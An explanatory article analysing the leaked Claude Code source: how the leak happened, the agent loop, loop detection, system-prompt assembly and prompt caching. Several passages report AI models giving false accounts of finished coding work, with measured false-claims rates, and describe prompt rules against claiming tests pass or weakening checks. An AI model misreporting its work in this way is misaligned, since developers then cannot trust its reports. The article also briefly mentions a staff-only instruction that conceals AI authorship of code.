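# What the leaked Claude Code source revealed about Anthropic's agent harness design

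## What leaked and what the code can prove

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, takes a request in plain language, then reads the user's files, runs commands and edits code to carry it out. It runs in code editors and in a terminal, where developers type commands. On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published a debugging file that let anyone recover the program's readable source code. The company's documentation explains how to use Claude Code but gives little detail on how it works, so developers and researchers turned to the leaked code to find out.

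That code does not contain Claude, the language model on which Claude Code relies. A language model takes in text and produces more text. It does both in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word, and Anthropic bills by the token. A model alone cannot open a file or run a test. For that it needs a harness, meaning all the software around the model that turns it into an agent. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, put the relation as a sum: an agent is a model plus a harness. (The word has another use in the field. An evaluation harness is software that runs a finished agent against a set of test problems.)

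*Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) follows the request "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts" through the whole program. Suppose the file holds automatic checks on a website's login code, and one check fails. The harness sends the model the request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request that the harness run a named function, in this case a shell command that runs the project's tests. The harness checks the call against the user's permission rules, runs it and sends the error message back to the model. Further calls might read the login file, change a line in it and run the tests again. This cycle, called the agent loop, repeats until the model replies with only text, which ends the turn.

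A model's context window limits how many tokens it can handle in one call. At the time of the leak, the limit was 200,000 tokens for Anthropic's older models and a million for the Claude 4.6 series. Error messages and file contents accumulate in the window during a long repair, and a good part of the harness exists to keep them within the limit.

Feature flags matter for nearly every claim about the leak. A feature flag is a switch that includes, hides or activates a piece of code for some builds of a program or for some of its users. Flags let Anthropic ship different products from the same source code.

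### The leak

Anthropic distributed Claude Code through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Published packages usually contain compressed code, with comments removed and most names shortened. A source map is a debugging file that links the compressed code back to the original. *VibeGuard* (2026), which proposes an automatic check for this kind of leak, notes that a source map discloses the complete source if it includes the original text, in a field named sourcesContent, but reveals little if it records only positions.

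VentureBeat (2026) reported that version 2.1.88 of the package included a 59.8 MB source map. Chaofan Shou, an intern at the blockchain startup Solayer Labs, had announced the find on X by 4:23 a.m. Eastern time, with a link to the code. Copies spread across GitHub within hours.

Accounts differ on where the source was. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that the map pointed to a zip archive on Anthropic's own cloud storage. *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source*, a developer's reading of the files, reports that the whole source was embedded in the map, and gives the map's size as 57 MB. That is the same size as 59.8 million bytes, counting 1,048,576 bytes to the megabyte. Both locations could be right if the archive held a second copy. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, another developer's reading, measured about 30 MB of source, which would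 fit into a map of that size.

Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and described it as "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach". The technical record fits that description. *VibeGuard* points out that the fault lay in the contents of the published package, and that a check on the code repository would have missed it because a source map is a legitimate product of the build. How the error got past review is less clear. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, quotes security researcher Roy Paz of LayerX, who suspected that someone had taken a shortcut around the normal release safeguards. Anthropic told Nolan that nobody had bypassed them.

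Comments in the leaked code revealed some internal model names and test results. The leak did not include the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run Claude, and Anthropic said it exposed no customer data or credentials. This was the second such accident. In February 2025, an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way, and Anthropic withdrew the software and took the public code down.

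Anthropic does not appear to have officially released the source code after the leak. In July, Barbaste and colleagues still had to work from a circulating copy because no official release existed, and Liu and colleagues state that the rights belong to Anthropic. Some early commentary, including *Claude Code Open-Sourced* (2026), reports that the company made the repository officially public. The confusion may come from a different GitHub repository that Anthropic did maintain in public. *Claude Code Exposed*, a long technical walkthrough of the leak, counted about 279 files in that repository, mostly plugins, examples and configuration templates, with none of the core program.

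### Two studies of the source

Most published accounts of the code are blog posts, many of which appeared within days of the leak. Two longer studies are more credible, and they used different methods.

Liu and colleagues, from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and University College London, published theirs in April 2026. They identified design questions that anyone building a coding agent has to settle, such as how to run the loop or what to do when the context window fills up. Then they traced Claude Code's solutions in version 2.1.88 to particular files and functions, and compared them with those of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. They sort their evidence into three tiers. Claims from Anthropic's own documents show what the company intends. Claims that cite a file and function in the leaked code are, in their view, the strongest. The weakest claims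 come from community analysis, the comparison with OpenClaw or inference about patterns in the code. They say source code cannot confirm why Anthropic designed something as it did, which flags are on in production, how often a given path runs, or how unshipped functions behave.

A broader study, published in July 2026 by Barbaste and colleagues from Inclusive Brains and the Wavestone AI Lab, compares eleven harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI, across seven subsystems that range from the agent loop to extensions. The researchers also worked by reading code rather than by measurement, and they ran no common set of tasks on the eleven systems. They call their Claude Code analysis "the weakest link on reproducibility". Readers can fetch the same code for the other ten systems from public repositories, but for Claude Code the researchers had only the March snapshot.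 By July Anthropic was shipping version 2.1.206, which is 118 version numbers later than that snapshot.

They also disclose that they used Claude, through Claude Code, to analyse the source and draft the text, and say they checked the findings against the code before keeping them. That is a reasonable safeguard, but outsiders will struggle to test how well it worked because the authors left out line numbers, which they expected to go out of date. Liu and colleagues name files and functions throughout and sometimes give line ranges, so a reader with a copy of the code can find their mistakes more easily.

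Barbaste and colleagues compared April and July versions of eight of the systems and found that inventory claims, such as the number of tools, became outdated within weeks. Structural claims, such as the type of loop, held up better, though three of their own April observations needed substantial revision by July. Both studies rest on the March code, so where they agree, they confirm a reading of that code but not the behaviour of the later versions Anthropic had released by July.

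### From source code to behaviour

In a post about the leak, "Claude Code does X" can mean that the code for X exists, that Anthropic includes it in the public build, that it is switched on, or that it works well, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The leak is most useful for proving that a feature exists. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026) describes a verification agent, a second agent with read-only access that has to check any substantial piece of work, such as one that edits three or more files. The leaked source contains the code for this agent, but it serves only Anthropic's own staff, and the build process strips it from the version that customers receive. If the login repair spread to three files, only an Anthropic engineer would get the extra check.

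Build-time flags control the stripping. When a flag is off, the build tool deletes the code behind it from the published program. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* counted 89 such flags, with 960 references across the source. The readable source alone therefore doesn't show whether a function made it into the public build. Confirming that requires checking the compressed package that customers installed.

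Code can also be included in the public build without running. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* and *Claude Code Exposed* both report that if the model's reply to the login task hits its length limit, the harness raises the limit from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens and tries again. Neither post mentions that, according to Liu and colleagues, the retry depends on a flag in GrowthBook, a service that lets Anthropic switch functions on and off remotely. The leaked files show that the program checks this flag, but they don't contain the flag's value, which can differ between users and change at any time.

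Some features were clearly switched on. The harness loads 19 of its tools unconditionally, including those that run shell commands and read or edit files. Watching Claude Code repair a test shows these tools in use, which is as good evidence as the source code that they are on.

None of this shows that a function works well. According to VILA Lab's *Dive into Claude Code*, the web page that accompanies the study by Liu and colleagues, the harness checks shell commands for danger before running them but skips the check when a command has more than 50 parts, because it would otherwise freeze the interface. A reader who knew only that the check existed would overrate it. Reading the source can reveal a flaw like this, but it can't answer most questions about quality. For example, it would take an experiment to find out whether the harness's way of trimming old messages helps the model fix more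 tests.

Absence is treacherous too. *Claude Code Source Leak* (2026), a summary on a website about Codex CLI, reports that the code has no automated tests and draws conclusions about Anthropic's engineering discipline. But a source map covers the files that went into the published program, and developers normally leave their tests out of it. Missing tests are what one would expect to see whether or not Anthropic had written any. (A companion article on the same site lists test suites among the leaked contents.)

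### Why the published counts disagree

Even simple facts about the snapshot vary from one account to the next.

| Source | Lines of code | Files | Built-in tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | about 512,000 | about 1,884 | up to 54 |
| Barbaste and colleagues | 500,000 or more | not given | 43 |
| *Notes from Reading Claude Code's Leaked Source* | over 512,000 | 1,902 | not given |
| *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* | not given | 2,203 | over 40 |
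| *Claude Code Exposed* | not given | over 4,600 | not given |
| *Claude Code Source Leak* | 163,318 | not given | not given |

The better figure for the number of lines is 512,000. Liu and colleagues give it for the files they worked with, and most of the press reported something close to it. The page that gives 163,318 doesn't explain the count and mentions a different total, 64,464, further down. *Claude Code Open-Sourced*, published on the same website on the same day, gave 512,000. The 163,318 figure may cover only part of the code, but nobody has shown which part.

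The file counts probably differ because people counted different things. The choice of file types could explain totals ranging from 1,884 to 1,902, but not one above 4,600. The larger total probably includes outside libraries, which a source map normally lists alongside a company's own code. *Claude Code Source Leak* counts 74 npm packages that Claude Code depends on, and including their files could easily double the total. *Claude Code Exposed* does not say whether it included them.

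There may be no single right number of tools. The 54 that Liu and colleagues count is a maximum, made up of 19 unconditional tools and 35 that appear only under certain flags, on certain operating systems or for certain kinds of user. It describes the source code rather than any particular user's copy. They also found about 42 tool directories in the source, close to the 43 tools that Barbaste and colleagues list. The number available to the model in a given session ranges from three in a stripped-down mode (for running commands, reading files and editing them) to more than 40 in a full internal build.

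The widely repeated figure of 46,000 lines for Claude Code's "QueryEngine" is a mistake. *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak* gives that figure and calls QueryEngine the program's largest component. *Claude Code Exposed* counts 1,295 lines in QueryEngine.ts and 1,729 in query.ts, which holds the agent loop. Liu and colleagues give the size of QueryEngine.ts as 47 KB. A 46,000-line file of that size would average about one character a line, whereas 1,295 lines would average about 36, which is ordinary for code. Somebody almost certainly read a file size as a line count. Many file listings use units of 1,024 bytes, and 46 of those come to 47,104 bytes, which matches both figures. QueryEngine.ts is not the largest file either, since main.tsx, where the program starts, is 804 KB.

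### The 1.6 percent figure

The most quoted statistic about the leak is that only 1.6% of Claude Code is "AI decision logic" and the remaining 98.4% is infrastructure. It is usually credited to Liu and colleagues, but their paper attributes the estimate to "community analysis of the extracted source", without naming the analyst or describing a method, which puts it in the weakest of the paper's own three tiers. VILA Lab opens its summary by stating the figure as fact, without that attribution. Semafor's *Research pulls back curtain on Claude* quotes the paper's sentence without the opening words that credit the community, and presents the rest as the paper's explanation.

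The 1.6% figure is also hard to reproduce. It would be about 8,200 of the 512,000 lines, but the agent loop in query.ts and the wrapper in QueryEngine.ts together have 3,024 lines, or 0.6%. The estimate must have included something else, perhaps the instructions to the model or the code that contacts Anthropic's servers, or been based on a different total.

Even if the split is roughly right, "AI decision logic" was bound to be a small share of the codebase, because Claude's decisions come from the model's weights, which are not in the code. VILA Lab calls the other 98.4% "deterministic infrastructure", meaning code that gives the same result every time. But two of the functions that the study places outside the core loop call a model themselves, one to judge whether an action is too risky to run without asking and the other to summarise a conversation that has grown too long.

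A component's share of the code also doesn't measure how much it contributes to performance. The terminal interface is drawn by a single file of 5,005 lines, almost three times the length of the file with the agent loop, but that doesn't mean the interface does three times as much to fix the login test. Semafor infers from the statistic that models are becoming less important than the infrastructure around them. That may be true, but testing it would require changing the harness while keeping the model fixed, then changing the model while keeping the harness fixed. The file sizes show only that, in version 2.1.88, the code that calls the model and passes on its tool calls was a very small part of the program.

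## The agent loop

The code that calls the model and passes on its tool calls is in query.ts, mostly in a function named queryLoop. Here is a simplified version, without error handling and with only the most common way of stopping:

```
function queryLoop(settings, conversation):
    state = new State(conversation)
    repeat:
        messages = trimToFit(recentMessages(state))
        reply = callModel(settings, messages)
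        if reply has no tool calls:
            return reply
        results = empty list
        for each call in reply:
            if allowed(call):
                add run(call) to results
            else:
                add "permission denied" to results
        state = new State(messages + reply + results)
```

Liu and colleagues divide the function's work into nine steps. For the request "Fix the failing test in auth.test.ts", they go as follows:

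1. Settings: the function reads the values that stay fixed for the whole request, such as the standing instructions and the choice of model.
2. State: it creates one object for everything that changes along the way, including the messages and a count of recovery attempts.
3. Context: it collects the conversation since the last summary. In a new session that is little more than the user's request.
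4. Trimming: up to five routines shorten the messages if they take up too much of the context window.
5. Model call: the harness sends Claude the messages, the instructions and the list of tools. Claude's first reply contains a call to the shell tool, with a command such as `npm test`.
6. Dispatch: the harness picks the tool call out of the reply and schedules it.
7. Permission: it checks the call against the user's rules and asks the user if necessary.
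8. Execution: it runs the command and adds the output, here the error message from the failed check, to the conversation.
9. Stop check: the reply contained a tool call, so the function goes back to step 3.

The first two steps happen once per request, and the other seven repeat. The code can jump back to the top of the loop from seven places. At each one, it replaces the whole state object instead of changing parts of it, so a jump can't leave the state half updated.

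Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a page of its developer documentation, takes a nearly identical repair through to the end. Claude's first reply runs the tests, and three fail. The second reads the login code and the test file. The third edits the login code and runs the tests again, and this time they pass. The fourth contains only text, a short report that the bug is fixed, so the loop ends. (Anthropic calls each of these four rounds a turn. Liu and colleagues generally use the word for the whole sequence, up to the text-only reply.)

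### One loop for every interface

People can use Claude Code in a terminal, in a code editor, as a single command inside a script, or through the Agent SDK, a kit for building the same agent into other software. In the leaked snapshot, all of these ran the same function, queryLoop. They could share it because it is an async generator, which returns results one at a time while it is still running. These results are events, such as a piece of Claude's reply or the output of a test. The terminal displays them, and the SDK passes them to the developer's program.

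If Anthropic built a separate engine for each interface, it could tune each one to its surroundings, but it would have to make every change to the loop in each one. It seems to have kept the single loop since the leak. Anthropic says the SDK includes a copy of the Claude Code program and runs the same loop.

The QueryEngine class is only a wrapper around this loop, and most of its code is bookkeeping. It manages a conversation for the SDK and for scripts, holding the messages, a cache of file contents and the means to cancel. It passes each new user message to a function called query, which starts queryLoop. Liu and colleagues found that the interactive terminal calls query directly, and they quote a developer's comment on the class that puts the terminal's use of it "in a future phase". *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* presents QueryEngine as the wrapper for every kind of session, including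 interactive ones, which therefore appears to be wrong.

### How the loop stops

Liu and colleagues list five conditions that end the loop:

- The model's reply contains no tool calls.
- The loop reaches a maximum number of rounds, if the user or developer has set one.
- The conversation is too long for the context window, and attempts to shorten it have failed.
- A hook, which is user-supplied code that runs at a fixed point in the harness, tells the loop to stop after a tool has run.
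- The user or the calling program cancels.

*Inside Claude Code's Source Code* counts 11 exit conditions but names only some of them. One that it names, an exhausted budget, isn't among the five listed above, so that list covers the main conditions but not all of them. Anthropic also documents a spending limit, and by default the SDK limits neither spending nor rounds.

Requests normally end through the first condition, which is a weak test of whether the work is done because the harness checks only for tool calls. If Claude edited the login code and announced a fix without rerunning the test, the loop would end just as it does after a real repair. To catch such cases, developers can add a hook that checks the result when the agent finishes. Hermes, an open-source agent from Nous Research, has such a check built in. Barbaste and colleagues report that Hermes rejects the final answer and continues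 the loop when the model has changed code but produced no fresh evidence that the change works.

### How the loop recovers from errors

When a reply hits its length limit, the harness can raise the limit and try again. If the reply is still too long, the harness inserts a message telling the model to continue. Liu and colleagues found that the harness makes at most three such recovery attempts per turn.

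A conversation can also outgrow the context window despite the trimming in step 4. If Anthropic's server rejects a request as too long, the harness first tries to substitute a compressed view of the history. If that fails, it summarises just enough old messages to free some space. It does this at most once per turn, since it could otherwise repeat the process indefinitely, and gives up if the request still fails. Both remedies are behind build-time flags, so some builds may have lacked them.

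If the model fails, the harness can switch to a fallback model. According to *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, when this happens partway through a reply, the harness discards the unfinished reply, removes reasoning that the fallback model can't use, tells the user about the switch and continues the conversation.

Anthropic has extended this part of the harness since the leak. Anthropic's *v2.1.166* release notes, from June 2026, list a new setting for up to three fallback models, which Claude Code tries in order when the main model is overloaded or unavailable. That version also retries once on the fallback model after an unexpected error that it would not otherwise retry, but it still shows login failures and rate limits to the user immediately. By October, release notes from Anthropic (2026) also covered automatic model switches after a flagged message and a retry mode that lets unattended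 sessions wait for a usage limit to lift.

### Why the loop contains no plan

Claude decides to run the test first, and the harness carries out that decision. queryLoop has no specific steps for "find the bug" or "write the fix". The loop is an example of ReAct, a pattern in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, using the result of each action to decide what to do next. Claude can write a plan, and Claude Code has a planning mode and tools for tracking tasks, but the loop can run without a plan.

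Graph-based frameworks put more of the plan into code. In LangGraph, a widely used one, a developer defines stages and the permitted moves between them. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents, one of which, Prometheus, uses LangGraph. Prometheus records whether it has reproduced a bug, and the harness uses that record to choose the next stage. Within a stage, the model picks its own tools. A developer can inspect a graph like this, save its progress and resume it later, but has to foresee the routes it will need. If the login test fails because of a badly installed package rather than the login code, Claude can change course in its next reply, whereas a graph needs a route for that case.

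Other agents search over alternatives. Moatless Tools, also in Rombaut's sample, tries several possible next actions and scores the results from -100 to +100. It passes the scores back to earlier steps, then explores the promising branches further. Claude Code's loop commits to each action and cannot go back to an earlier point to try a different one.

An agent can make mistakes during a long task and still succeed. When it reads the output of a failed test, for example, it can often correct its mistake in the next round. yoichiozaki's *Reading the Design Space of a Production AI Agent* repeats a common calculation: an agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete 100 steps without an error only 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, of the time. The chance of completing the task is higher than this if the agent can correct its errors.

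Search also requires a way to undo actions. Moatless Tools tracks its edits in memory without writing them to disk. DARS-Agent, another agent Rombaut examined that uses search, resets an isolated container and replays every action from the start. Claude Code normally works on the user's machine, where a shell command can delete a database or publish a package. No harness can reliably undo such actions, which is probably a better reason for the simple loop than the time it saves.

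Most coding agents are built the same way. Seven of the 13 that Rombaut studied use a plain ReAct loop as their main structure, and none of the eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues studied runs on LangGraph or any similar framework. Barbaste and colleagues suggest that developers prefer code they can debug easily when an agent is changing real files. Neither study tested whether a graph or a search would fix more bugs with the same model, so the loop's popularity doesn't show that it works best.

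### Two simpler loops

Aider, an older open-source coding tool, leaves less to the model. The user chooses which files the model sees, and the model has no tools. The model writes its edits as text, and Aider applies them, runs a code checker and the tests, and sends any errors back for another attempt, up to three times by default. In the login repair, Aider would check each edit automatically, whereas Claude Code depends on Claude to run the test again. But Claude can look for the cause in files the user didn't mention.

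Mini-SWE-Agent, a research baseline, has the same basic loop as Claude Code in roughly 100 lines. It calls the model, runs the shell commands in the reply, adds the output to the conversation and repeats. The shell is its only tool, and it never shortens the conversation. It is deliberately small, to test how much a model can do with very little help, and its reported benchmark scores are in the same range as those of far larger harnesses. Beyond this basic loop, much of the code in Claude Code's query.ts handles trimming, streaming and recovery.

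### When the agent repeats itself

A model can get stuck, such as by making the same faulty edit and running the same test again and again. Barbaste and colleagues list Claude Code's detection of this as "None (manual)", meaning the user has to notice and interrupt. *Inside Claude Code's Source Code* reports one narrow safeguard, in which the harness rejects further attempts to use a tool without asking after the user has denied it five times in a row. The limits on retries and emergency summaries only keep the harness's own recovery code from looping.

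Later versions may still lack a general repetition detector. None of Anthropic's documented outcomes for the loop refers to repetition, and its release notes for 14 October to 10 November 2026 don't mention such a detector.

Gemini CLI has two ways to detect a stuck agent. The first reduces each tool call to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and stops the loop after five identical calls. It also stops the loop after ten identical chunks of text. This takes very little compute, but it misses repeats that differ by even one character. So after 30 rounds on one request, Gemini CLI also starts using a model to check, at varying intervals, whether the agent is stuck.

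OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, looks for five patterns:

- the same action with the same result
- the same action with repeated errors
- the model talking to itself without acting
- two steps that alternate, such as making an edit and reversing it
- repeated errors from a full context window

Comparing results as well as actions helps with a job like the login repair. Running `npm test` several times is normal if the code changes between runs, and the changing output is a sign of progress.

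The main argument for a detector is that it would save money. Rombaut reviews earlier studies of coding agents, including one by Bouzenia and Pradel, who found that failing runs tend to repeat actions without adapting to the results. Another found that failing runs were 12 to 82% longer than successful ones, and a third that failed attempts used up to four times the resources. These studies covered other agents, mostly with older models, and don't show that a detector would have turned failures into successes, but stopping a stuck agent earlier would still have saved money. In August 2026 a user of the code editor Cursor described the problem in *Agent enters infinite loop re-reading the exact same file range* and warned that it could cause huge bills because there was no automatic cutoff.

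The main argument against loop detection is the risk of false alarms. An agent waiting for a long build to finish may have good reason to check its status twenty times. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* explains that its detector is off by default because strict settings can block legitimate repeated calls. Pi, a deliberately minimal open-source agent, omits detection on principle, and OpenAI's Codex CLI has none either. Better models may also need less supervision. Releasebot's *Anthropic Release Notes* lists a feature that looks for harness code "written for older models", such as loop limits.

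False alarms are a reason not to stop the agent automatically, but a detector can respond in other ways. OpenCode, another open-source agent, asks the user what to do after three identical calls in a row. Hermes adds a warning to the tool's output after two identical failures and leaves its automatic stop switched off. Claude Code could do either without interrupting much legitimate work.

Someone watching the terminal can see the repetition and press a key to stop it, so the omission matters mainly in unattended runs, especially as the SDK has no default limits. Anthropic recommends a budget for agents in production, and its sample code for fixing failing tests sets a maximum of 30 rounds to "prevent runaway sessions". A cap like that limits the cost of a stuck agent, but it can also cut off a long repair that was about to succeed.

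## The system prompt and how it is assembled

At the start of a request, queryLoop reads the system prompt, the standing instructions that set out Claude's role, rules and surroundings. The harness puts this text before the conversation. Claude retains nothing between calls, so the harness resends the system prompt with every call, along with the tool definitions and the conversation so far.

Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, regrets that Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its consumer apps but not the one for Claude Code. Developers could already extract much of the text before the leak. *Claude Code System Prompt* (2025) reproduces a version that its author captured in December 2025, almost four months earlier. The leaked source added the instructions that only Anthropic's staff received and the developers' comments explaining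 why some instructions were there. No public copy of the program had contained either.

### A fixed part and a changing part

Barbaste and colleagues found that the harness builds the prompt from 12 to 15 named sections. A marker called SYSTEM_PROMPT_DYNAMIC_BOUNDARY divides them into two groups:

- Before the marker come Claude's identity, the system rules, guidance on coding tasks, advice on using tools, and tone. This text stays the same from one session to the next.
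- After it come guidance for the current session, memory, details of the user's machine, the preferred language, a scratchpad, and instructions for any tools connected through MCP (Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking outside tools and data to a model). The harness works these sections out during the session, and reuses a stored result where it can.

In the login repair, a rule about how to edit code would come before the marker, and the name of the user's operating system would come after it.

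According to *Claude Code Treats Its System Prompt Like Infrastructure*, a function called splitSysPromptPrefix goes through the sections in order, labels everything before the marker for "global" caching and leaves everything after it without a caching label.

### What caching saves

The harness puts the fixed sections of the system prompt first so that the server can reuse its work on them. Before a model can reply, the server has to process every token in the request. Prompt caching stores the results for the opening stretch of a request, called the prefix, and reuses them when a later request begins with exactly the same text. If one character changes, the server reprocesses everything from that point on. A prompt that opened with the current time would almost never match, whereas putting the time at the end would cause little reprocessing.

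Anthropic had explained this principle before the leak. gu-log's *Inside Claude Code's Prompt Caching* (2026) summarises a February post by Anthropic engineer Thariq Shihipar, which gave the order as fixed instructions and tools, then the project's instructions, then the session context.

The savings are large. Suppose the fixed prefix is 20,000 tokens long and a session makes 50 calls. Writing tokens to the cache costs 125% of the normal input price, and reading them back costs 10% on most models:

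- First call: 20,000 × 1.25 = 25,000
- Next 49 calls: 49 × 20,000 × 0.10 = 98,000
- Total: the price of 123,000 ordinary tokens

Without caching, the same 50 calls would cost as much as 1,000,000 tokens. Caching saves money from the second call onward, when the total is 1.35 times the price of the prefix instead of twice.

The discount has since grown. In October 2025, Anthropic charged 10% for cache reads on every model. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* now lists lower rates for several of its newest models, while the price of a write is still 125%. For the same 50 calls, current prices work out as follows:

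| Model | Price of a cache read | Equivalent in ordinary tokens | Cost with caching | Cost without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10% | 123,000 | $0.01 | $0.10 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5% | 74,000 | $0.15 | $2.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | 5% | 74,000 | $0.30 | $4.00 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.5% | 49,500 | $0.40 | $8.00 |

(The Haiku row uses the rate for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. All the figures leave out the conversation itself, which the harness also caches as it grows.)

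The calculation assumes that the cache never expires. By default, an entry lasts five minutes from the start of the last request that used it. The calls in a login repair usually follow one another within seconds, so the assumption is reasonable unless the user takes more than five minutes to answer a permission question. One such delay turns a cache read into a write and raises the total at the 10% rate from 123,000 to 146,000. If every call came more than five minutes after the last, the total would be 1,250,000, and caching would cost more than not caching.

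Anthropic also sells a one-hour cache, where writes cost twice the normal price. The example would then come to 138,000 tokens, slightly more than with the five-minute cache if there are no gaps and slightly less if there is one gap. Anthropic's *How Claude Code uses prompt caching* explains that Claude Code requests the one-hour cache for the main conversation of subscribers who are within their plan's limits. Customers who pay by the token get the five-minute cache unless they change the setting.

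How widely users share a cached prompt is less clear. *Claude Code Treats Its System Prompt Like Infrastructure* takes the "global" label to mean that all users share one stored copy. But under Anthropic's current API rules, organisations never share a cache, even if their prompts are identical. The label may have had a special meaning on Anthropic's servers in March, but the leaked code runs on the user's machine and doesn't show how the servers handled it. Today the cache is in effect limited to one folder on one machine, because the system prompt names the folders where Claude keeps its memory and each conversation includes the working directory.

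The leaked harness cached within the organisation instead of globally when the user had connected MCP tools. This is probably because tool definitions come before the system prompt in a request, so one user's extra tools change the prefix for everything after them.

### Protecting the cache

According to Shihipar's post, copied on zachary-blog.vercel.app, the Claude Code team runs alerts on the share of requests that hit the prompt cache and declares an incident when it falls too low. A good hit rate lets Anthropic offer subscribers more generous usage limits. The leaked source includes a file called promptCacheBreakDetection.ts, which, according to claude-code-inspect.pages.dev's *Prompt Cache Strategy*, keeps fingerprints of the system prompt and the tool definitions, among other things, and logs a diagnosis when a change in one of them breaks the cache.

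*Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) relays reports that two bugs still broke the cache around the time of the leak, one in the standalone program and one in resumed sessions. Uncached tokens cost users 10 to 20 times as much as cached ones, and more than 500 people reported running through their usage limits in a similar way, though the bugs may not have caused all of those cases. Similar problems appeared later. Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* for September 18, 2026 lists a fix for a bug that dropped part of a session's first message when the user continued the session, causing a complete cache miss.

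Much of the current design follows from the need to keep the cached prefix unchanged. When a user turns on planning mode or changes Claude's output style, the harness adds the new instructions to the end of the conversation rather than editing the system prompt. If a user resumes a session after upgrading Claude Code, the session keeps its old system prompt by default until the harness summarises the conversation. Switching models always means rebuilding the cache, since each model has its own, so when the loop moves to a fallback model the next call is slower and more expensive.

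Users can now see some of what the leaked file recorded for Anthropic. Since version 2.1.251 the `/usage` command has shown a session's cache hit rate and number of misses, and since 2.1.260 it has also shown the likely cause of the last miss when the harness can identify one.

### What the instructions ask for

Barbaste and colleagues read the prompts of all eleven harnesses in their study. Claude Code's instructions in the March snapshot cover these subjects, among others:

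- Brevity: Claude should keep its messages short, and use emojis only if the user asks for them.
- Code style: it should make the change the user requested without adding features, tidying other code or building for hypothetical needs. It should generally read code before proposing changes to it.
- Tools: it should use the dedicated tool for a job, such as reading a file, in preference to a shell command, because the user can then follow and review the work more easily.
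- Commits: it must not commit changes, meaning record them in the project's version history, unless the user explicitly asks.
- Honest reporting: it must not say that tests pass when the output shows failures, or weaken a check to get a passing result.

The rule against unrequested changes appears in similar wording in six of the harnesses, which suggests that their developers all ran into models that did more than they were asked. In the login repair, the rule means fixing the fault without rewriting the rest of the login code.

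The prompts' rules on risky actions mainly address accidents, such as destroying work in the version history, exposing passwords or running dangerous shell commands. None of the eleven prompts lets an agent push code to a shared repository or rewrite a project's history on its own initiative. Barbaste and colleagues also report that none contains an instruction to refuse harmful requests, and conclude that developers leave this to the model's training. That finding is doubtful for Claude Code, because the prompt captured in December 2025 has such an instruction near the top. It allows authorised security testing but tells Claude to refuse help with destructive techniques, software supply-chain attacks and evading detection for malicious purposes. Anthropic may have removed the instruction by March, or the researchers may have missed it.

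All of this is guidance, and Claude can fail to follow it. Liu and colleagues point out that the code enforcing permissions is separate from the model's reasoning, so a manipulated model can't switch the checks off. A rule that exists only in the prompt has no code to enforce it. Barbaste and colleagues give an example from OpenCode, where the editing tool's description includes a warning that an edit will fail if the model has not read the file first, but they looked for code that enforces this and found none.

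### Staff prompts and the false-claims figures

The build process, which strips staff-only code from customers' copies, identifies an Anthropic employee's copy by a setting called USER_TYPE, with the value "ant". (One staff-only set of instructions, which conceals that an AI wrote the code, raises questions of its own.)

Two of the differences between staff and customer copies concern subjects on the list above. Staff copies limit Claude to fewer than 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the closing summary, while customer copies just ask for brevity. Barbaste and colleagues describe the limits as an experiment. The section that forbids false claims of success also went to staff first. If Claude said it had fixed the login test while the test was still failing, it would break an explicit rule in a staff copy but not in a customer's.

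Giving the honesty rule only to staff looks bad for Anthropic, since customers could have benefited from it too. But testing instructions on staff first is a sensible precaution, because a new rule can have side effects. For example, a model told not to overstate its results might hedge about work it has finished.

The comments in the code give a more specific reason for the rule. VentureBeat reported that they list a false-claims rate of 29 to 30% for version 8 of a model codenamed Capybara, up from 16.7% for version 4. They also mention an "assertiveness counterweight", meant to stop the model from restructuring code too aggressively. So Anthropic had measured an increase in false claims between versions, and its prompt for staff contained a rule against them. Staff may have needed the rule sooner because they were trying out the newer versions, though the published accounts don't confirm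 this.

The figures are for Capybara only. VentureBeat identifies it as a variant of Claude 4.6 but doesn't explain how it knows. It also reports that Opus 4.6 had a different codename, Fennec, so 30% can't be taken as the error rate of Opus 4.6 or of Claude in general. VentureBeat doesn't explain what the percentage measures either. It could be the share of replies with at least one false claim, the share of all claims that were false, or the failure rate on a test that Anthropic designed to provoke false claims.

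Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's published safety report on Fable 5, puts the rate of dishonest summaries of coding work at 4.6% for Fable 5 and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. The Sonnet 4.6 figure is more than twice the rate for Capybara v8, but the two tests probably measured different things. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that false reports about finished work were a known problem in Anthropic's models of early 2026 and that a later model did much better on the company's own test.

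Other developers also write instructions to address the faults of particular models. Hermes sends its strictest tool-use rules to models from OpenAI, Google and several other companies, but never to Claude. Comments in its code cite the failures its developers had seen in each model.

### Codex's prompts come from a server

OpenAI's Codex CLI has a separate prompt for each generation of model. Early versions included these prompts as text files. Barbaste and colleagues found that by July 2026, Codex was downloading them from OpenAI's servers as part of a list of available models, and kept a built-in copy of the list in case the download failed. The prompts have a slot for a personality, which the user can set to friendly or pragmatic.

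This arrangement lets OpenAI change an agent's instructions on the day it releases a model, without waiting for users to update the program. Anthropic normally changes Claude Code's prompt by releasing a new version of the program. But readers can no longer tell from Codex's public source code which instructions are in force. The old text files are still in the repository, unused, and a reader could easily mistake them for the current prompt.

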